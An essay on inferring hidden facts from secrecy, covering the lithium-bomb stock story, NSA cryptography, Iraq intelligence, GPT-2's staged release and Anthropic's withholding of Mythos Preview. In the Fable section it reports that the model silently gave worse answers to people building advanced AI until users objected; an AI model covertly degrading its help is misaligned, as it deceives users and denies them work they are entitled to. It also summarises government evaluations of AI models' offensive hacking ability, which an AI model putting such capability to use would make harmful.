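Economists are fond of an inference made by Armen Alchian. He worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, when the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry. The first American hydrogen device, tested in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, which must be kept extremely cold. RAND's economists wanted to know what would replace it, but the physicists refused to tell them.

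Alchian looked up the makers of the likely materials in a government yearbook and followed their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose much more than the others. He wrote a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND quickly told him to withdraw. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a bomb fuelled by solid lithium deuteride, and the explosion was the largest in the country's history.

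The memorandum no longer exists, so the story depends on what Alchian remembered decades later. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the prices from old newspapers:

| Date | Price of Lithium Corp. | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 | |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | Lowest price of the year |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 | |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.875 | Last trading day before the test |
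| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 | After press reports of a huge hydrogen explosion |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | |

Alchian recalled the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. It was actually barely $5 in late December and did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. He may have misremembered the prices or the dates. If he did his study in January, as he said, he was working from a much smaller rise than he described.

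The lithium company's shares returned 461% over 1954, while the three other companies in Newhard's comparison returned between 61% and 64% and the Dow Jones index 43%. Newhard argues that secret information was gradually reaching the market. That is plausible, especially as insider trading was then largely legal, but there were also public reasons to buy the shares. Manufacturers wanted more lithium for greases and ceramics, and on 30 November 1953 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in hydrogen bombs in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret model, so anyone who bought the shares in February could have got the idea from the newspaper.

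Comparing several metals was a good way to rule out a general rise in share prices or in demand for exotic metals, but it could not rule out good news about lithium unrelated to bombs. Even heavy government buying would not have proved that lithium was the fuel, because it is also a source of tritium, another bomb ingredient.

In *Explosive returns*, Struby examined whether the rise in late 1953 was statistically unusual. Compared with the company's average weekly return from January to July, the gains became significant in mid-November. This was about two weeks before the earnings report, so people who knew the earnings early may have been buying. The result also depended on the choice of baseline. When Struby ended the baseline in June instead of July, the gains no longer passed the usual 5% threshold. With data from after the test added to the baseline, the gains were generally insignificant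 until the end of March 1954.

One of the four companies had to do best, so an observer who picked the best performer would have had a one-in-four chance of being right by luck. Suppose Alchian began with no favourite and thought such a strong performance three times as likely for the producer of the bomb metal as for any other company. His odds on lithium would rise from 1/3 to 1, or from a probability of 25% to 50%. That is a useful result, but it isn't enough to identify the fuel. People probably think his evidence was stronger than it was because his answer was correct.

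### One secretive agency, several different truths

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes for the United States and also helps design American encryption standards. Having both jobs gives it a motive to secretly weaken the standards, and cryptographers have suspected it of doing so for fifty years.

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and it became a national standard in 1977. Its central components are substitution tables, which replace short groups of bits with others. The NSA was involved in designing the tables, and neither it nor IBM would explain the choice of entries. Critics suspected a hidden weakness that would let the agency read other people's messages.

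In 1990 two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from the differences between the results. The DES tables resisted this much better than random tables would have. Coppersmith confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers had built in safeguards against the attack from the beginning. Because of those safeguards, the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes of text chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith had helped design the tables and so had a reason to defend them, but Biham and Shamir's result did not depend on his word. The designers had kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack.

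The same agency also made DES weaker. According to its own declassified history, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, it helped strengthen the tables but tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the cut from 64 to 56 left 256 times fewer to try. Critics could work this out without inside knowledge. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in a day, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built one for less than $250,000 that took under three days.

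The NSA had therefore protected DES against a clever attack that other countries might discover, but left it open to an expensive one that the NSA could afford more easily than most. The people who accused the agency of sabotage and those who defended it were both partly right.

Some accusers had motives of their own. In the early 1990s the NSA developed a digital signature method, and supporters of RSA, a patented rival, claimed that it contained a back door, which nobody has since shown to exist. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) mentions that the agency may simply have wanted an alternative to RSA because of its high licensing fees.

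The case against Dual_EC_DRBG was much stronger. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody can predict, and Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators that NIST, the American standards body, approved in 2006. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It also holds a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to make the next secret number.

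Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can take one output, try the possible values of its few missing digits, multiply by d to get the next secret number, and then predict everything the generator produces. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from the points P and Q alone, but whoever chose the points could have chosen d first. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, demonstrated this in 2007. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door, because they could not show that anyone knew d.

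Other facts made the innocent explanation seem less plausible. The generator was far slower than the other three, and nobody had explained where the points came from. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states without qualification that the agency inserted a back door. Nobody has published d, but the mathematics and the leak together leave little doubt.

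After that, people looked again at some older curves, which NIST had published in 2000 and which now secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each, an arbitrary number that a scrambling procedure turns into part of the curve's equation. The scrambling is practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could have designed a weak curve and then found a seed to match it. But an agency that knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve. Critics asked why the NSA hadn't used something like the digits of pi, which everyone would have trusted.

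In 2019 NIST told Steve Weis, a researcher who had asked where the seeds came from, that it had no relevant documents, according to correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best available account came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled making the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". One view expressed on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) was that no serious person would still worry about the seeds if someone found an English phrase that produced them.

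In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, which by then included Weis, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a phrase (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Valsorda independently rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The clock times run from May 1997 to April 1998.

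This leaves very little room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. If the NSA could also have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves that each starting time produced, it had about 2^30 options. The best-known theory of how it might have cheated, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, assumed 2^70, about a trillion times as many. The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the ones it skipped, though the factor of 16 more than allows for them.

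The NSA gave no public explanation for the DES tables, the points in Dual_EC_DRBG or the seeds. The tables turned out to be stronger than they looked, the points almost certainly hid a back door, and the seeds were harmless. When an organisation habitually explains almost nothing, its silence about one choice has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Dual_EC_DRBG differed from the other two because there was a working method of attack that used known mathematics. The theory about the seeds required a class of weak curves that nobody had found, and Koblitz and Menezes argued that such a weakness was unlikely to have escaped outside researchers for so long. The agency's record was a fair reason to be more suspicious of the seeds, though it wasn't evidence about the seeds themselves.

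### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, giving these weapons as a main reason. The team that searched the country afterwards found some old, abandoned munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

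Iraq had behaved like a country with something to hide. It had obstructed United Nations inspectors for years and could not account for weapons it had once owned. Full cooperation might have ended the sanctions that were crippling its economy, so analysts found it hard to see why a government without weapons would refuse. They put the probability that an Iraq without weapons would obstruct inspectors far too low, and so treated the obstruction as stronger evidence of weapons than it was.

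Saddam Hussein had other reasons for secrecy. He wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years, to think he might still have chemical weapons. He also feared that inspectors would reveal his movements to people who wanted to kill him. Iraq had done much of the destruction of its weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it would have struggled to prove its innocence even if it had tried harder.

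Past experience led analysts towards the wrong conclusion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American intelligence had thought. Iraq's secrecy had concealed weapons that time, and analysts did not want to underestimate the country again.

Much of the other evidence was weaker than it looked. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. Nearly all the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. Satellite photographs seemed to show growing activity at suspected chemical sites, but a presidential commission pointed out in 2005 that the satellites had also started photographing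 those sites more often.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections without finding any weapons stockpiles. Some officials took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them, but it should have made them less confident that the stockpiles existed. Suppose an official thought there was an 80% chance that Iraq had stockpiles, and a 50% chance that inspectors would have found them if they existed. After the inspections, the odds should have fallen from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability from 80% to 67%. A higher chance of discovery would have lowered it further.

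Robert Jervis, whose distinction between signals and indices came up earlier, examined the intelligence failure over Iraq in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion. This seems right, because Iraq's history made it reasonable in 2002 to think it probably had some weapons. The agencies' serious mistake was to be so sure of it.

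### What the better inferences had in common

The best evidence in these cases was hard to explain innocently. Physicists who were just busy with other war work would have stopped publishing on other subjects too, and a well-meaning designer had little reason to prefer a slow generator with unexplained points. The suspicions about the DES tables and the curve seeds started from secrecy alone, and the agency involved was secretive about everything. Iraq's obstruction was similar evidence, because a frightened dictator with hostile neighbours would have been secretive with or without weapons. An outsider trying to learn from a lab's secrecy should first check how secretive the lab is about things that don't matter.

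How much the observers claimed also mattered. Flyorov inferred that a project existed, and Shumow and Ferguson showed only that a back door was possible. The agencies that assessed Iraq claimed to know about existing weapons, current production and a nuclear programme that would probably produce a bomb within the decade. Each claim needed its own evidence, but the agencies often used their confidence in some claims to support another.

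Recollections were poor evidence, even when they came from people who had been there and had no obvious reason to lie. The prices Alchian recalled do not match the newspapers, and Solinas's joke had nothing to do with the seeds. In both cases the correction came from evidence that other people could check. Years from now, former lab employees will no doubt describe what their companies had in 2026, and their accounts will also need to be checked against such evidence.

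How sure someone needs to be also depends on what they intend to do. In 2007 a software company could drop Dual_EC_DRBG and use one of the other three generators with almost no effort, so even a 10% suspicion of a backdoor was reason enough to switch. Starting a war requires much better evidence. For AI labs, a modest suspicion might justify a regulator asking to see test results, but would not justify shutting a lab down.

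### Why famous cases give no success rate

The share of right answers among these cases is not a reliable guide to how often outsiders are right, because people retell these stories for being striking. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 guesses about secret programmes and 200 are right. If a right guess has a 10% chance of becoming a well-known story and a wrong one has a 1% chance, the well-known stories will consist of 20 right guesses and 8 wrong ones. Someone who studied only those stories would think outsiders were right 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

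Wrong guesses tend to become famous only when they have serious consequences, as in Iraq. An economist who followed the wrong metal, or a physicist who noticed a gap in a journal that had no particular cause, tends to be forgotten. Outsiders also never guessed at some secret programmes, and those failures don't appear in collections of cases.

Proof of sabotage is also more likely to come out than proof of innocence. Someone who finds proof of sabotage has a strong reason to leak it, but few people would risk prison to reveal that an agency had used an ordinary random number generator. It took 26 years to clear the curves of suspicion. Some of the suspicions that remain open may be unfounded but unresolved because nobody has a reason to look for the proof.

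## Does holding back a model show that it is dangerous?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and enough has come out since to judge that decision. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive social media posts.

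### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the timetable. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI. Synced (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
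| February | 124 million | OpenAI expected that some other researchers could reproduce its results |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI thought many others could train a model as capable as this one |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had already released larger models |

Critics almost immediately accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to get media attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release in comments to MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all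 the fanfare was warranted". The institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover.

The publicity may even have encouraged the people OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, though less by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the media attention after the launch, and judged that the people involved lacked the skills to do much.

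Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from building similar models. Students at Brown University published one, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. By August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. This was consistent with OpenAI's statement in February that withholding the model would only limit who could release such a model first and give people time to discuss it.

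OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had feared. Nobody had publicly released a language model of that size until August, so few people could have misused one for most of the nine months. Monitoring public forums would also have missed anything a government was doing in private.

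OpenAI's research partners tested the danger more directly. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. So GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but the monitors found nobody doing it on any scale. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

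Outsiders could learn more about OpenAI than about GPT-2 from the original decision to hold the model back. The decision showed that the company took misuse seriously enough to annoy other researchers. But OpenAI called it an experiment in the announcement and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In November the company acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the community a "test case" of a full staged release. By then OpenAI was mostly demonstrating a procedure, so anyone who took the last three months of delay as a sign of danger was misled. The demonstration had some success. *The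 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the release sparked debate but that some people still recommended the method.

### Three explanations for withholding Mythos Preview

Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March, after a data leak. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and committed up to $100 million in free usage.

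Anthropic said it held the model back because it was dangerous. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with the same model could have exploited flaws like these before anyone fixed them. Anthropic also said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson suggested commercial reasons for a narrow release. Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing products, so serving Mythos would leave fewer chips for other customers. A narrow release would also help Anthropic keep its prices up by making it harder for rivals to copy the model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Thompson thought the danger was also real, and he supported the effort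 to fix software flaws.

Another possible motive was marketing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites the interview as background to a formal model of warnings. Calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, which could have helped Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, so his remark is weak evidence.

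"Marketing" here could mean that Anthropic exaggerated an ordinary model, or that it advertised a real advance as dramatically as it could. Outside tests can refute the first claim but not the second, because a company can use a true result as advertising.

| | Danger | Scarce compute | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free or cheap for defenders who can't pay | High enough to limit use, then falling as supply grows | High, to suggest quality |
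| Partners | Organisations responsible for widely used software | A few customers who can pay a lot | Famous names |
| Later release | When safeguards are ready, with hacking restricted | When chips are available, with use rationed | When attention is most valuable |
| Outside tests | A large gain in hacking ability | Any result | Ordinary results if Anthropic exaggerated, otherwise any result |

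The price and the partners did little to distinguish between these explanations. Free usage for defenders fits the danger explanation best. At the list price, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens of output, which is a lot for a company short of chips to give away. But a fixed allowance also limits use, and it costs Anthropic less than its face value if the price is above the running cost. Choosing the Linux Foundation as a partner makes sense if the aim was to fix software, but would be odd if the aim was to earn money. Amazon and Google fit every explanation, since they run critical software, have plenty of money and are famous, and they had also invested in Anthropic.

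Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have more than doubled the number of users, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The White House objected, apparently for the two reasons given in the first section, security and compute. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Anthropic denied compute was a problem. The denial alone is weak evidence, but a company that couldn't serve its existing customers would be unlikely to propose doubling their number. The proposal is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage, at least for a programme of this size. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic could have offered to the general public. After the White House objected, narrow access was also weaker evidence of what Anthropic itself believed.

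### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and soon published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. One is a set of separate puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

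The other test simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These results measure capability under favourable conditions. How much damage the model would do if it were released publicly also depends on who would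 use it and how quickly defenders could respond.

In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Model | 32-step company network | Industrial simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
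| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the company network, a gap at least as large as 6 against 3 would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The industrial simulation, which no model had completed before, is some further evidence that the newer version was better.

GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on the company network. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 anyway, and no cyber catastrophe followed, which sceptics took to mean that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that part of the disagreement came from people comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

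Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the estimates fit Epoch's view that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known flaws.

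The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for up to $100 million of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was any better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

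The security company XBOW also tested Mythos Preview, which missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW called the model a major advance, but found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money. This complicates the explanation that Mythos Preview was held back because it is dangerous, since an attacker with a budget cares more about the cost of a successful attack than about which model is most capable.

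### Why the tests counted for more than the decision

Altogether the tests make it very unlikely that Anthropic was dressing up an ordinary model. They also moved estimates much further than the decision to withhold it could. Take an observer who starts with a 20% chance that the model is far better at hacking than its predecessors. With the first section's figures for a compute shortage, news of the decision raises the estimate only to 27%. Suppose instead that the observer hears only that an outside institute has found the model to be the first to complete a long simulated attack. If the chance of that result is 0.7 for a model that is far better and 0.05 for one that isn't, the likelihood ratio is 14 and the estimate rises to 78%. (These numbers are guesses, but the second ratio would be much larger than the first on almost any reasonable ones.)

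Anthropic made this kind of checking easier by publishing a 244-page system card for the model alongside its decision. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. Outsiders could confirm or dispute the card's specific claims. Within a week of the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. In 2019 OpenAI had published a paper and a small version of GPT-2, but most outsiders couldn't test the full model without building their own, and people were still arguing about the fanfare six months later.

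Anthropic chose who got access, and a lab can pick testers or tests that suit it. AISI is a fairly good safeguard against this because it is a government body that had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023. The disappointing result from curl is also reassuring, because it shows that people with access were free to publish findings that were unflattering to Anthropic.

### Fable, Mythos and the same model twice

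On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for organisations that already had access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

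Sceptics such as Gary Marcus felt vindicated. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release, seen its valuation jump, then added some guardrails and put the model on sale. He also noted that the world had not ended. But only vetted organisations had official access during the two months that Anthropic held the model back, so there would probably have been no disaster even if it was dangerous. The lack of one is therefore almost no evidence either way.

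The release fits what Anthropic had said in April, that wider access depended on safeguards. Selling the model to everyone with its hacking abilities intact would have cast much more doubt on the idea that Anthropic had held it back because it was dangerous. But two months is a short time to develop adequate safeguards, and outsiders mostly had to take Anthropic's word that they worked.

Compute was evidently scarce too. Quartz (2026) reported that subscribers could use Fable at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which they would need credits until supply caught up with demand. Fable also cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. The compute explanation predicted both the limit and the lower price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially, but if Anthropic couldn't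 have served many more customers, it may not have lost much.

The comparison between Fable and Mythos, unlike the April decision, holds the cost of computing roughly constant, because two versions of one model should cost about the same to run. A shortage of chips can explain why Anthropic rationed Fable, but not why it kept the hacking abilities for vetted users. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a price of $8 and $40, less than a third of the original, but still offered the model only to vetted organisations. Governments account for part of this history, since Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the US government approved.

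Anthropic also accepted that Fable's safeguards would inconvenience some customers. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some people doing legitimate scientific and security work would get the weaker model. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to irritate paying customers like this, unless it mainly wanted to reassure regulators.

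Some of the restrictions look more commercial. Fable also refuses or hands over requests that look like attempts at distillation, which protects Anthropic from cheaper rivals. At launch, it gave worse answers to people trying to build advanced AI without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* describes the angry reaction, after which Anthropic agreed to notify users. A lab could have safety reasons for limiting help with AI research, but the limits also hinder its competitors. The list of blocked topics was better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the general statement that the model was dangerous, and it pointed to more than one motive.

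The marketing explanation is harder to assess because it fits almost any sequence of events. Fortune noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share sale. If both withholding the model in April and releasing it in June count as marketing, neither decision is much evidence that marketing was the motive. Thompson returned to the subject in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, where he sympathized with the cynics but also called Fable very impressive.

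Anthropic could easily have believed that the model was dangerous while also lacking the chips to sell it widely and enjoying the attention. Any one of these might have been enough to keep the model off the market in April, in which case there is no single real reason. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one rules out the others. The claim that it was all hype does conflict with the danger explanation, and the tests are strong evidence against that claim.

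### Is giving up an ability more informative?

A lab could also release a weakened model instead of holding it back. Suppose a lab removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The lab's previous model scored 30%. The lab then publishes the new model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers.

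Making a model worse at hacking is clearly better evidence of what a lab believes than withholding it. A company short of chips might withhold a model to save computing, but it has no such reason to make the model worse at hacking. A lab also loses little revenue from a delay if it can sell the same model a few months later, whereas this lab's product is permanently weaker in one respect. A lab that didn't care about misuse would have less reason to weaken its product this way.

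Other motives could still explain the lab's choice. It may want to reassure foreign customers or governments, and perhaps few of its customers pay for hacking skills anyway. Announcing the original 90% also advertises how good the model could have been. Outsiders can download the released model and check the 80%, but they have to take the lab's word for the 90%, and so for how much performance it gave up.

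The removal also doesn't show that the released model is safe. The model still scored 50 points higher than the previous one. It would have scored 60 points higher without the removal, so the lab gave up a sixth of the gain. The lab also can't rely on safeguards like Fable's, because people who run a model themselves can leave out any filter around it. They can also train it further, as the Middlebury team did with GPT-2, and may restore some of what the lab removed.

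On balance, weakening a model in this way would be better evidence that a lab is worried about misuse than Anthropic's April decision was, mainly because a compute shortage can't explain it. It would not be better evidence that the model is dangerous. The score of 80% is more useful for judging that than the decision to lower it, just as AISI's results were more useful than the restriction on Mythos Preview.

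### What a quick release shows

People can also overestimate how strongly a quick release suggests that a model is safe. In the first section's example, a lab withheld a dangerous model with probability 0.52 and a harmless one with probability 0.32, allowing for its errors of judgement, so it released them with probabilities 0.48 and 0.68. A release should therefore lower an estimated 20% chance that a model is dangerous only to 15%. If a lab releases everything it makes, a release is no evidence of safety.

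A lab may release a risky model because it no longer thinks that withholding it would help. In 2019, OpenAI said it was releasing the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 partly because many others could train something similar. That reasoning can be sound, but a model can be dangerous even when releasing it adds little risk. A lab may also release a risky model because a rival is about to launch a similar one, so waiting would lose sales and might prevent very little harm.

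Sometimes the lab doesn't decide when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further through simulated attacks when it had a larger computing budget, and it was still improving at the highest budget the institute tried. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulation that the earlier one couldn't, although Anthropic hadn't announced a new model. An observer who judged the risk at launch, whether from the lab's willingness to release the model or from a good outside test, would need to reassess it when users got more computing power or the lab updated the model.

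## What do warnings and silence reveal about a lab's progress?

A lab that discovers a dangerous ability in an internal model can warn people about it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or keep the discovery to itself. Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk doesn't cover this choice, because it deals with claims that listeners can't check, and a lab can often prove what it has found, for instance by giving software makers a list of flaws to check. The lab can withhold such evidence but can't fake it, so outsiders have to decide what to infer when it says nothing.

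### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that withholding evidence should often fail. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score between 0 and 60, with every score equally likely. Every lab knows its own score, can publish it for free but can't fake it, and wants outsiders to think its model is safe. If no lab published, outsiders would assume the average, 30, so labs with more than 30 would publish. Outsiders would then assume that a silent lab had about 15, so labs with more than 15 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a score of 0 has no reason to publish, and outsiders can treat silence as proof of the worst result.

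The argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a lab has a result at all, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose only three-quarters of labs have run the test, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Unravelling then stops at a score of 20. Half of the silent labs are untested and would average 30 if tested, and the other half are hiding scores below 20, which average 10. Outsiders therefore assume a score of 20 for any silent lab, so a lab that scored 15 does better by staying silent.

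It also fails if disclosure harms the lab, for example by helping rivals, a case Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose every lab has run the test, but publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points. Labs below 20 again stay silent, and outsiders assume that they scored 10 on average. A lab with exactly 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it has no reason to prefer either.

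Silence is still bad news in both examples, though less bad than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. To judge how bad, an observer needs to know whether the lab is likely to have a result and what it would lose by publishing it. Flyorov could infer something from the missing fission papers because he knew American physicists had been working on fission, but outsiders rarely know which tests a lab has run on an internal model.

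Outside observers may not know which results a lab would regard as bad news, since the lab may want to impress investors and reassure regulators at the same time.

### What companies leave out

If unravelling worked well in the AI industry, companies would publish almost everything they safely could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, and the average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a particularly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

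The gaps fit Verrecchia's explanation fairly well. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing, and how people use their models, all of which could teach a rival a lot. Publishing details of training data can also invite lawsuits, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Silence about training data is therefore very weak evidence about what a model can do.

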